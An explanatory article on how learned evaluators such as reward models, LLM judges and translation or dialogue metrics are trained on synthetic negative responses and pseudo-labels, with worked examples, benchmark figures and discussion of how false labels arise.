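# Training evaluators on synthetic negatives and pseudo-labels, and the risks of learning from their own labels

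## What a learned evaluator is and where its labels come from

A learned evaluator is a model that has learned from examples to score or compare the outputs of other models. Developers use one when no simple program can judge the output, such as a summary, a translation, or a piece of advice. The examples need labels that separate good outputs from bad, and for years people supplied them by reading outputs and choosing between them. Much of the training data is now generated automatically. A developer has a model produce a bad response on purpose (a synthetic negative) and attaches a label that no human gave (a pseudo-label). Such data is cheap, but an evaluator trained on it may learn to detect traces of how the responses were made instead of differences in quality.

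*Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup that covers most cases. The evaluator receives an instruction that sets the task and criteria, the original question, and one or more responses. It outputs a judgement, optionally preceded by a written critique. Depending on the task, the judgement is a choice between two responses, a grade from 1 to 5, a verdict of correct or incorrect, or the location of a faulty step.

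Evaluators are used both to train models and to measure them. In training, their scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where an algorithm adjusts a language model so that its outputs score higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering and best-of-N sampling as uses, the latter meaning that a system generates several answers and returns the one with the top score. In measurement, evaluators stand in for human raters. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) notes that many popular leaderboards rely on a single fixed judge model. The same flaw does more harm in training, where it becomes part of what the model is optimised for, than on a leaderboard, where it misranks some models.

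### Reward models, judges and learned metrics

For the prompt "My train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When do I arrive?", response A, "At 16:15", is correct and response B, "At 16:05", is wrong.

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number. For example, it might return 1.5 for response A and, in a separate run, 0.5 for response B. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually build one by taking an ordinary language model and adding a small layer that converts its final internal state into a score.

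A judge is a language model that evaluates by writing out its reasoning and then a verdict. Given the prompt and both responses, it might write that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, add this to 14:40, and finish with "A". The instructions matter a good deal. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, a chatbot test, which includes instructions to explain briefly, to avoid favouring longer answers or the answer that comes first, and to give the verdict of A, B or a tie in an exact format. As *JudgeBench* (2024) explains, reward models score each response independently and the higher score wins, while pairwise judges compare the two directly. Unlike a reward model, a judge can therefore change its verdict when A and B swap places.

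Machine translation and dialogue researchers call their learned evaluators "learned metrics". One example is MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built at Google and describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025). It can take a source sentence, a translation and a human reference translation, and it returns a quality score. In their sample input, the source is Czech and the reference reads "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The candidate translation is identical except for the spelling "draft". The input specifies British English as the target language, so the metric has the information it needs to count that spelling as an error. For one of the scales it predicts, professional translators mark errors, generally at 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a translation with one major and two minor errors scores 7 and a flawless one scores 0.

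### The pairwise loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. The chosen response need not be correct, Lambert notes. It only has to beat the alternative. Training rests on a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which assigns every item a hidden strength and turns the difference between two strengths into a probability. With r_c for the score of the chosen response and r_r for the score of the rejected one:

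```
P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Loss = −ln σ(r_c − r_r)
```

For the train prompt, with A as chosen, r_c is 1.5 and r_r is 0.5. The difference is 1, the probability σ(1) is 0.731, and the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. If the two scores were swapped, the difference would be −1, the probability 0.269 and the loss 1.313. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its score difference has magnitude 1 minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

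The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself. The formula also has no term for where the label came from. A wrong label changes the model more when the model had separated the two responses more clearly. If a reward model puts A above B by 3 points and the pipeline mistakenly marks B as chosen, the loss on that pair is 3.05, compared with 0.05 under the correct label.

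Judges and metrics are usually trained on other objectives. MetricX-25 is trained to predict numerical scores directly, while a judge can learn from written judgements, which count as correct if they match the label.

### How developers test an evaluator

The commonest test is accuracy on preference pairs that people have labelled or checked. An evaluator gets a pair right if it places the chosen response above the rejected one, so guessing yields 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 such pairs in four sections:

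- Chat (358 pairs) sets clearly better chatbot answers against worse ones.
- Chat Hard (456) contains trick questions and rejected responses that look good but miss the instruction.
- Safety (740) covers both requests that a model should refuse and harmless requests that merely contain alarming words.
- Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code in six programming languages, and reference solutions in mathematics with a model's wrong ones.

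A further section of older preference test sets counts at half weight.

Disagreement between human annotators limits how accurately an evaluator can predict their labels. Lambert and colleagues put that limit at 60 to 70% for some of those older sets. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had two members of their own team label the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. The two agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summarisation ones. The sample is small, but an evaluator with 65% accuracy on summarisation labels like these may have little left to learn from them.

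RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In five of the six domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Prompts | How the responses came about | What settles the label |
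|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Ordinary outputs, plus outputs of models under orders to make subtle factual errors | Two language models, which must agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Ordinary outputs | A program that checks the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Ordinary outputs | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Ordinary and specially prompted outputs | Rubrics and a manual check |
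| Focus | 495 | Good answers to the prompt, and answers to a slightly rewritten one | The recipe itself |
| Ties | 102 | Specially prompted outputs | A manual check |

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An evaluator does well if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 2.0 for "red", 1.6 for "green" and 0.5 for "brown" satisfy both conditions.

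In Focus, Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand but not each example, so the test labels are pseudo-labels too. Chat Hard in the first RewardBench also draws 226 of its 456 pairs from subsets built with similar but different prompts. An evaluator trained on bad answers made this way has already seen the kind of bad answer used in the test, so its accuracy there is weaker evidence about mistakes that models make on their own.

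When humans have given scores instead of choices, researchers measure rank correlation. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that the metric and the humans order the same way, minus the number they order oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Four translations make six pairs. If the metric matches the human order on five, τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, and the pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) uses both measures, computing τ once within each sample and once over all translations pooled. The two τ values can differ because a metric can order the versions of one sentence well and still fail to put easy and hard sentences on a common scale. Juraska and colleagues use a version of pairwise accuracy that allows for ties.

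### Why developers avoid human labels

Human preference labels cost far more than AI-generated ones. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, and a preference from a strong AI model at less than one cent. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30 in labour alone, based on a project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Their synthetic pairs cost 1.02 cents each for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarisation, including the cost of generating the responses. Human labelling is also slow to organise. Lambert says a smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches.

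Crowdworkers can choose between two restaurant recommendations, but choosing between two proofs or two patches to a database engine takes an expert. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that direct human evaluation costs more as reasoning traces get longer, and that on problems near or above expert difficulty, even an expert may need a model's help to find the error.

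Labels also become outdated. Annotators compare outputs from the models available at the time, and a year later the models make different mistakes. The old labels are still correct for the old responses, but an evaluator learns little from them about the errors it now has to catch. Lambert describes a working assumption in the field that the best preference data comes from the model in training or its close relatives, which means buying new labels for each generation of models. Xu and colleagues drew mostly on datasets from 2024 and later for this reason.

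Pseudo-labels are not necessarily better than human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but collecting more pairs does not remove bias. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

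### Three sources of labels

When no human picks the "chosen" response, the label can come from how the response was produced, from another model's judgment, or from the judgment of the evaluator being trained. The train prompt, with responses A ("At 16:15") and B ("At 16:05"), can get its label in any of these ways.

A label by construction comes from how the response was produced. For example, a developer gives response A to a model with the instruction to add an arithmetic error, and the model returns response B. The pipeline labels A as chosen and B as rejected without checking either. Wang and colleagues use a less direct method, in which a model alters the prompt and then answers the altered version. If the alteration changes a duration to 85 minutes, "At 16:05" is a correct answer to the altered prompt and a wrong answer to the original. In Lambert's example, a model writes one poem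 about a goldfish under the rule that every sentence must begin with "g" and another without the rule. The first poem becomes the chosen response to the prompt that includes the rule.

A label made by altering a response to make it worse is right only if the original really is better and the alteration does damage that matters for the prompt. If the original gave the wrong time, a model told to change the time might correct it, and the corrected version would be labeled as the bad example. Even a reply taken at random from another conversation sometimes fits. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (2020) excluded short replies, which can suit almost any conversation, and had annotators check a sample of the rest. They confirmed 95% as irrelevant, which leaves about one label in twenty in doubt. But these labels don't depend on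 anyone's ability to spot the error, so they can be correct even on pairs that every available judge would get wrong.

When the label comes from another model, that model compares A with B and its verdict becomes the label. The responses can then be ordinary outputs, with no planted error. Banerjee and colleagues had one model write two candidate responses and a second, larger model compare them 32 times in random order, and they took the majority verdict. The labelling model must be able to tell the better response from the worse, which for the train prompt means getting the addition right. Repeated votes remove errors that vary from one run to the next. If the labelling model has a consistent preference, such as for the longer answer, all 32 votes are biased the same way and the majority only makes the label look more certain.

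The evaluator can also label the pair itself. A reward model partway through training scores A and B, labels the higher-scoring one "chosen", and then trains on the pair. The label is right only if the model already ranks the pair correctly. If A is better but the model scores B higher, the pairwise loss widens the gap in B's favour, which is the basic hazard of self-training.

One common procedure, which fits none of these neatly, is to have a program compare each response with a stored answer, such as "16:15". Xu and colleagues sample up to 20 responses per question from a range of models and grade them this way. They also use data made by inserting errors into correct function calls. Yang and colleagues class stored answers as a source of reward separate from learned evaluators and from signals inside the model. The label is as reliable as the stored answer and the comparison, but the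 method works only for questions with a single answer that somebody has already worked out.

Evaluators were being trained on pseudo-labels by 2017, when *RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues) introduced a metric for open-ended conversation that did not need the many human scores an earlier learned metric had required. Its training data paired each query from a Chinese web forum with its real reply and with a reply chosen at random from elsewhere in the data, and a network learned to score the real reply higher by a set margin. Translation metrics kept closer to human labels. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) trained on three kinds of human judgement, and MetricX-25 still relies mainly on human ratings, with a small share of synthetic bad translations, many of which are assigned a fixed score of 25. Labels from another model became prominent with Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic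 published in 2022, in which a language model picks the better of two responses according to a written principle. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) argued that strong language models could stand in for human raters, and developers began to train smaller judges on the verdicts of larger ones. From 2024 some judges were trained without any human preferences. One of these, the Self-Taught Evaluator of Wang and colleagues, trains on its own written judgements when they agree with a label known from how the response pair was constructed. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), in its survey of training recipes, lists it alongside J1, a judge trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic pairs, and several general-purpose judges that still take their labels from a stronger model or from human votes.

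## How synthetic negative responses are made

The easiest bad responses to make are also the easiest to recognise. A reply about soup is a reliably bad answer to a question about train times, but an evaluator can learn to reject it without learning anything about adding them up. It would learn more from an answer with one wrong digit, provided the digit really is wrong. Since 2017, developers have moved from obvious mistakes towards subtle ones, and much of the work has gone into keeping the labels correct.

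The table applies seven methods to the train prompt, in which the train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. The good answer is "You arrive at 16:15, because 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes." The negatives are illustrations, not outputs of real systems.

| Method | What goes in | Negative for the train prompt | The label is false if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reply | Replies from other conversations | "Yes, and the soup was lovely." | The reply happens to fit |
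| Scrambled words | The good answer | "Hour 16:15 minutes you because an at 35 is arrive 95 and minutes." | The meaning survives |
| Mask-and-fill | The good answer with gaps, plus another conversation | "You arrive at the wedding, because 95 minutes is an hour and two guests." | The new words also fit |
| Inserted error | The good answer and a type of error | "You arrive at 16:05, because 95 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes." | The original was wrong, or the change is harmless |
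| Contrasting prompts | The prompt, with a request for an unhelpful answer | "Trains are hard to predict. Wait and see." | The model answers well anyway |
| Weaker model | The prompt alone | "You arrive at 15:40, about an hour after you leave." | The weaker model gets this one right |
| Embedding space | Numerical representations of a labelled pair | A list of numbers, with no text | The shift outweighs the original difference |

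Other recipes cut a good answer short, or have a model answer a slightly altered prompt.

### Random replies and scrambled words

Tao and colleagues trained RUBER with random replies as negative examples, an approach that relies on a reply from one exchange rarely suiting another. *Towards Multilingual Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) describes a token coverage test that guards against exceptions by discarding random replies too close in meaning to the true one.

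Scrambling shuffles, drops or repeats words in the good answer, on the assumption that broken language makes a reply worse. Shuffling nearly always does, but dropping words may not. For example, "You arrive 16:15, 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes" is clumsy but still correct.

In *Learning an Unreferenced Metric for Online Dialogue Evaluation*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of negative to train a metric called MaUdE. They also translated real replies into another language and back, and added the resulting paraphrases as good examples so that MaUdE would not penalize a change of wording alone. MaUdE scores replies from 0 to 1. On held-out conversations, it scored the true reply 0.87 higher than a version with repeated words and 0.73 higher than a shuffled one, but only 0.30 higher than a version with missing words and 0.29 higher than a random reply. Spotting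 a repeated word takes no understanding of the conversation, and success at it is weak evidence that a metric agrees with people. MaUdE's correlation with human ratings, averaged over eight qualities such as fluency and making sense, was 0.24.

Developers noticed early that some negatives were too easy to detect. *DynaEval* (2021), a metric for whole conversations, uses negatives in which one turn comes from a different conversation or one speaker's turns are out of order. Its developers decided against shuffling both speakers' turns because the result would be very easy to tell from a real conversation.

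### Mask-and-fill

An evaluator trained on random negatives can classify almost every training example correctly by checking whether the reply shares its topic and words with the conversation. That rule is useless for comparing real systems, because their bad replies are usually on topic. In *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) try to stop evaluators from relying on it by creating negatives that share the conversation's topic and words but are still wrong.

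They first read on-topic bad replies and sorted the mistakes into seven kinds: wrong people or things, wrong times or tenses, contradictions, lines that belong to the other speaker, replies that do not address the last turn, the wrong tone or conversational move, and poor language. In one example, the reply to "What are you going to do on Monday?" is about a celebration yesterday.

Mask-and-fill produces such mistakes automatically. A program takes either a true reply, a line from the conversation, or a reply retrieved for its similarity, and blanks out at least two random stretches of text. A version of GPT-2, an early language model, fills the gaps. It learned to do this using the right conversation as context, but to make negatives it receives a random one. In one example, it filled a gap in a reply about enjoying a hotel stay with "the marriage".

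The label is correct if words that fit the random conversation are wrong in the real one. To make this more likely, Gupta and colleagues prevented the model from restoring the deleted words, cut the probability of the ten most closely related words by a factor of 100, and discarded results that differed from the original by fewer than two content words.

Their second method gives the model keywords from the real conversation and everything else from a random one. The model produced "We will bring our license and documents" as a response to "How long did it take you to get your license?" A variant replaces about half of the keywords with related words, such as "holidays" for "christmas".

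The main test used DailyDialog++, the dataset from *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*. Crowdworkers had written bad but on-topic replies for 9,259 of its 16,900 training conversations. Gupta and colleagues trained the same classifier several times, each time with five random negatives per conversation plus five from the method being tested. They measured how well it told good replies from bad ones and how its scores correlated with 1,500 human ratings, mostly of replies from real dialogue systems. For most methods, three annotators also checked 500 negatives and counted those that were acceptable replies.

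| Extra negatives in training | Accuracy against human-written negatives | Accuracy against random negatives | Rank correlation with human ratings | Acceptable replies among 500 negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More random replies | 77.8% | 89.3% | 0.313 | 5 |
| Replies retrieved by word match | 84.4% | 87.7% | 0.350 | 10 |
| Rule-based edits | 77.2% | 88.6% | 0.388 | no count |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.5% | 88.3% | 0.361 | 3 |
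| Keywords and related words | 87.0% | 89.3% | 0.401 | 4 |
| Human-written | 91.2% | 88.0% | 0.371 | 2 |

Gupta and colleagues' on-topic negatives raised accuracy against on-topic mistakes by nearly ten points and lowered it against random ones by at most a point. Training on human-written negatives gave the highest accuracy on test examples from the same crowdworking task, but a lower correlation with human ratings of real replies than the keyword method. Gupta and colleagues also used rule-based edits from the summary checker FactCC, which swap names and numbers or negate sentences. These didn't help against human-written negatives but gave the second-highest correlation with the ratings. Accuracy on one kind of constructed negative was therefore a poor guide to which training data would produce scores that track human opinion. The top few correlations are too close to rank those methods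 with confidence, though all of them improve on training with random replies alone.

The count of acceptable replies may also be too low. Most people would accept one of the mask-and-fill negatives that Gupta and colleagues print, which responds to an offer to clean the table with "Oh, thank you. You have helped a lot."

### Inserting a named error

Current models can damage an answer on request, without using gaps or random conversations. When asked only for a bad answer, a model may produce the same few flaws repeatedly, so many developers specify the type of error.

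In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) made synthetic negatives for autoformalisation, the translation of mathematics from ordinary language into code that a proof checker can read. They collected 17,825 correct translations and listed 28 error types. One type arises because the proof checker Lean computes 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a statement can look right but mean something different in Lean. Claude Sonnet 4 identified which error types could apply to each translation and wrote a faulty version for each type, about 70,000 in all. Lean accepted 56,673 of these as valid code. Claude then compared each faulty version with the original and assigned it an error type afresh, and 52,521 passed this check.

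Because the same model inserted the errors and checked them, it could repeat a misunderstanding in both steps. A manual check of 200 samples, in which 98% had correct labels, is better evidence of label quality. The resulting evaluator's advantage over general-purpose models was smaller on naturally occurring mistranslations, and on one test set it did worse than several of them.

Simple rules can insert errors too, if the responses have enough structure. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for agents that operate a computer. Given the task, the screen and the agent's next action, the critic judges whether the action is right. Recordings of people or agents completing tasks contain mostly correct actions, so the researchers used rules to derive wrong ones. These wrong actions repeat a click that has already worked, type before clicking on the text field, end a task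 too early, or click the wrong button.

Another rule places the agent on an unexpected screen and labels every action except "back" as wrong. These labels are only approximate, because a close button might work just as well.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether such manufactured errors work better as training data than errors that a model finds in existing recordings. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 negatives, which were either made by rules or picked out as wrong by GPT-4o. They tested it on 738 actions labelled by human experts. The F1 score in the table balances missed cases against false alarms.

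| Training | Correct verdicts out of 738 | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 430 | 58.3% | 66.2 |
| With negatives picked by GPT-4o | 409 | 55.4% | 67.3 |
| With rule-made negatives | 443 | 60.0% | 69.4 |

The model trained on GPT-4o's picks was less accurate than the untrained model, though its F1 was slightly higher. Wu and colleagues blame noise in the picks, and their main results support this. GPT-4o's own accuracy on the same 738 actions was 62.2%, so many of the 50,000 actions it rejected were probably fine. The model trained on rule-made negatives judged only 13 more actions correctly than the untrained model, which could be chance. Its lead of 34 actions over the model trained on GPT-4o's picks is more convincing. But GPT-4o was a weak labeller here, and a labeller with 90% accuracy might well have reversed the result.

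### Contrasting prompts

A model can also write both replies in a preference pair, under opposite instructions. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a model the same conversation twice. A short description in brackets before the assistant's turn asked for a helpful reply in one copy and an unhelpful one in the other, or for a harmless and a harmful one. They marked the reply to the positive (helpful or harmless) prompt as chosen, without checking the replies, and trained a reward model on the pairs.

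The two prompts should be worded as similarly as possible apart from the intended contrast. Any other difference can carry over into the replies and give the evaluator a second way to tell chosen replies from rejected ones.

In the usual procedure, a model answers one prompt twice and then scores both answers. The two answers are often about equally good, so the label is close to random. Yang, Klein and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem. In one of their examples, the user wants to spread a damaging claim about somebody. Both ordinary answers help, but the scoring model still scored one higher, 0.577 to 0.422. Under contrasting prompts, one reply advised against the plan and the other encouraged it.

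They compared the resulting evaluators on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons for each task.

| Model that made the data | Task | Scored afterwards | Contrasting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| 30 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 45.7% | 55.9% |
| 30 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 66.2% | 66.7% |

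Contrasting prompts did better in every comparison, but 52.4% is barely better than guessing. Human raters still preferred the chatbot trained with that evaluator to the competing one, by 5.62 to 3.38 on an eight-point scale for harmlessness. Yang, Klein and colleagues suggest that the human labels may contain errors.

The label is correct only if the model follows its instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) argues that models understand instructions imperfectly and that sampling is random, so the reply labeled positive is sometimes the worse one. To address this, its method also has the model score both replies.

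Whether relabelling helps depends on the model. When Yang, Klein and colleagues kept their contrasting replies but had the 7-billion-parameter model relabel them, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the original labels in 86% of harmlessness comparisons. The small model was better at writing a bad answer on request than at recognising one. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the figure was 55%, and for story outlines the relabelled data did better in 64% of comparisons.

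### Pairing a weaker model with a stronger one

Two models of different sizes can produce a preference pair without special instructions. Both answer the same prompt, and the pipeline marks the larger model's answer as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. This assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which is true on average but not for many individual prompts.

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, trained a reward model this way. They had five set-ups answer the same 10,000 queries. They ranked the set-ups by model size (7, 13 or 30 billion parameters) and by the number and quality of example conversations in the prompt. They say the assumption behind this ranking is "often wrong", and that the false labels made training unstable.

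They therefore added two filters. The first discards chosen answers that contain phrases like "I don't know". It also discards short chosen answers unless the rejected answer is even shorter, because short answers were often failed generations. The second filter keeps only pairs in which another reward model, trained on 20,000 pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, also scores the chosen answer higher. About 13,000 pairs remained. On a test of 221 pairs of responses, the finished reward model picked the more helpful, harmless or honest one 76% of the time.

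Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than what it would have written itself. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter model to answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on an established dataset that relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o's judgements. When GPT-4o labelled the same pairs, it preferred the larger model's answer in 80.5% of them.

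These experiments trained a language model directly on the pairs, without an evaluator, so they are only indirect evidence about evaluators. The reasoning partly applies to them, since a reward model also learns only from the differences within each pair.

Geng and colleagues prove their claim for a simple classifier. Represent each model by a list of weights, and let α be the cosine of the angle between those weights and the ideal ones. A perfect classifier has α = 1, and a classifier's accuracy is 1 − arccos(α)/π. A student with α₀ learns to prefer the labels of a teacher with α_c to those of a weaker teacher with α_r. Each update pushes the student along the difference between the two teachers, and the part of that difference that points towards the ideal is α_c − α_r, which is positive however weak both teachers are. Given enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student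 improves with high probability if

```
(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · s
```

where s measures how far the teachers' remaining errors line up with the student's. Take teachers with α_c = 0.5 and α_r = 0.3, which are right 67% and 60% of the time, and a student with α₀ = 0.8, which is right 80% of the time. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves as long as s is below 0.09. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles and s is close to zero. If the teachers share the student's mistakes, s can be large and the guarantee lapses.

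The same mechanism amplifies differences unrelated to quality. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that put 5.9 bold headings in a typical answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. After training, it put 81 in a typical answer. A fixed pair of generators differs in many such features as well as in quality, and an evaluator can learn any of them.

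### Negatives in embedding space

Generating text is slow, and a reward model does not strictly need it, because its score comes from the language model's final internal state, a long list of numbers called an embedding. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, generate new embeddings directly, in a method they call LENS:

1. Start from human-labelled preference pairs and compute the embedding of each response.
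2. Train a variational autoencoder, a small network that compresses each embedding to 16 numbers and reconstructs it.
3. Add random noise to the compressed versions and expand them again.
4. Pair the new "chosen" embeddings with the new "rejected" ones, and give them the labels of the originals.

The label is true if the noise leaves the order intact. Tao, Du and Li prove a bound on how much the score difference can shrink, measured by the best possible reward model:

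```
new difference ≥ old difference − noise term − reconstruction term
```

Pairs with the smallest original differences are the most at risk of ending up with a false label. If the two terms add up to 0.4, for example, a pair with an original difference of 1.0 keeps at least 0.6 and its label stays true, but a pair with a difference of 0.2 could end up at −0.2, which would make its label false.

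In the main test, each reward model picked the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the picks. Starting from 1,000 human-labelled pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, LENS raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20 when it expanded the data eightfold. The best text-based method reached 1.93, and its generation step took 3.6 hours, compared with 0.2 for LENS. Drawing embeddings from a normal distribution, without the autoencoder, cut the score to 0.94.

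The judge here was itself a learned evaluator, so part of the gain may reflect agreement with its preferences. Unlike text-based methods, LENS also doesn't let a person read a negative and check whether it is bad.

### Difficulty and false labels

Easy negatives teach a reward model little under the pairwise loss, which weights each pair's update by 1 minus the probability the model gives to the pair's label. If the model already scores the good answer 5 points above the reply about soup, the weight is 0.007. If it scores the good answer only 0.1 points above the version with the wrong digit, the weight is 0.475, about 70 times as large.

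Pairs with false labels pull as well, in the wrong direction. Suppose that a share f of the labels are the wrong way round, scattered at random. The average loss is then lowest when

```
σ(score difference) = 1 − f,   so   score difference = ln((1 − f) / f)
```

The best difference between good and bad answers is 3.9 points with 2% false labels, 1.4 with 20%, and zero with 50%. Random false labels therefore shrink the difference but do not reverse it while they are a minority.

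The labeling errors are unlikely to be random. Mask-and-fill mislabels short polite replies as negatives, because such replies suit many conversations. Using a weaker model's answers as negatives causes errors on easy questions, because the weaker model answers them correctly. If both models answer the train prompt correctly, their answers differ only in style, so the evaluator can learn only style from the pair. Such pairs may be the majority among easy questions, even if the error rate over the whole dataset looks tolerable.

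Experiments show that bad responses can be too similar to good ones or too different from them. Tao, Du and Li varied how far apart their autoencoder keeps good and bad responses. Some separation helped, but a strong setting lowered the final score, which they attribute to pairs that had become too easy. A moderate amount of noise also worked best, with a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 at a tenth of that level and 1.51 at a hundred times that level. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from pairs of differently sized models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion left the trained model worse than before. Geng and colleagues suspect that training had steered the model away from answers far better than its own, so false labels may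 not be the cause.

Harder negatives can carry fewer false labels than random ones. In the count by Gupta and colleagues, replies retrieved for their similarity to the conversation were acceptable twice as often as random ones. But mask-and-fill replies were acceptable less often than random ones, and human-written negatives, which were also on topic, were acceptable least often. The counts are tiny, between 2 and 10 in 500, but the differences probably arise because retrieval selects replies that resemble a good one without checking that they are bad, whereas crowdworkers know what is wrong with the replies they write, and mask-and-fill at least forces a change.

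A reliable check on the finished pair would also make harder negatives safe to use. Yang, Klein and colleagues pushed the two responses further apart, but they propose that developers with a strong enough scoring model could deliberately make them more similar.

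## How a model or repeated sampling supplies the labels

Evaluators mostly score ordinary model output, which has no deliberately planted mistakes. To label this output without human annotators, developers have another model judge it, or they sample a model many times and look at the outcomes of its attempts.

### A teacher and a student

By 2021 dialogue researchers had several learned metrics that worked on one kind of conversation and failed on others. *MDD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DEB, a metric trained on everyday chit-chat. Its scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.486 on chit-chat and 0.116 on conversations about factual topics (the measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1). *MDD-Eval* therefore uses human labels for one kind of conversation and has a model extend them to the rest.

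In such a scheme, the teacher model assigns the labels and the student model trains on them. The teacher here was RoBERTa-Large, a pretrained text encoder, trained on DailyDialog++ to classify a reply as relevant, adversarial (on topic but wrong) or random. DailyDialog++ has five replies of each class for each of 11,429 conversations, and people wrote the relevant and adversarial ones.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues then took four collections of human conversations, covering chit-chat, invented personas, emotional situations and factual topics. They produced new replies by scrambling, random selection and mask-and-fill, and added paraphrases and chatbot outputs. The teacher gave each reply a probability for each class, and they dropped every reply whose top class fell below 70%, such as one with 55% for adversarial, 35% for relevant and 10% for random. Using the teacher's labels also removed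 failed negatives, such as a mask-and-fill reply that still suited its conversation. About 2.6 million conversation-reply pairs remained, in equal numbers per class, and they trained the student on 600,000 of them to save time.

The student had the same architecture as the teacher. Its training minimised the sum of three losses:

- The label loss is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, so a student that gives it 0.8 has a loss of 0.22.
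- The consistency loss grows when the student's prediction changes after small corruptions to the reply.
- The masked-word loss comes from predicting hidden words in the conversations, which accustoms the student to the language of the new collections.

The trained student scores each reply by the probability it assigns to "relevant". The table shows correlations with human ratings on six test sets, averaged over five training runs.

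| Test set | Teacher | Student, label loss only | Student, all three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog (chit-chat) | 0.501 | 0.482 | 0.579 |
| Persona | 0.528 | 0.580 | 0.621 |
| Topical (factual topics) | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.520 |
| Empathetic | 0.345 | 0.404 | 0.374 |
| Movie | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.537 |
| Twitter | 0.249 | 0.258 | 0.227 |
| Mean | 0.371 | 0.442 | 0.476 |

The student gained most on factual topics, where the teacher was weakest. On chit-chat, where the teacher had been trained on human labels, the student with only the label loss was slightly worse than the teacher. On Twitter, the full student was worse than the teacher. The two extra losses lowered the correlation on tweets and film dialogue, neither of which was in the training collections, perhaps because these losses fitted the student more tightly to its training conversations. But they also lowered the correlation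 on the empathetic set, which the training data did cover, so that can't be the whole explanation.

Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues retrained three older metrics on the same four collections, using those metrics' own training methods, and the means were 0.317, 0.369 and 0.379. The comparison suggests that much of the student's gain came from the teacher's labels and the filter, not just from the extra conversations, although the older metrics also differ from the student in design.

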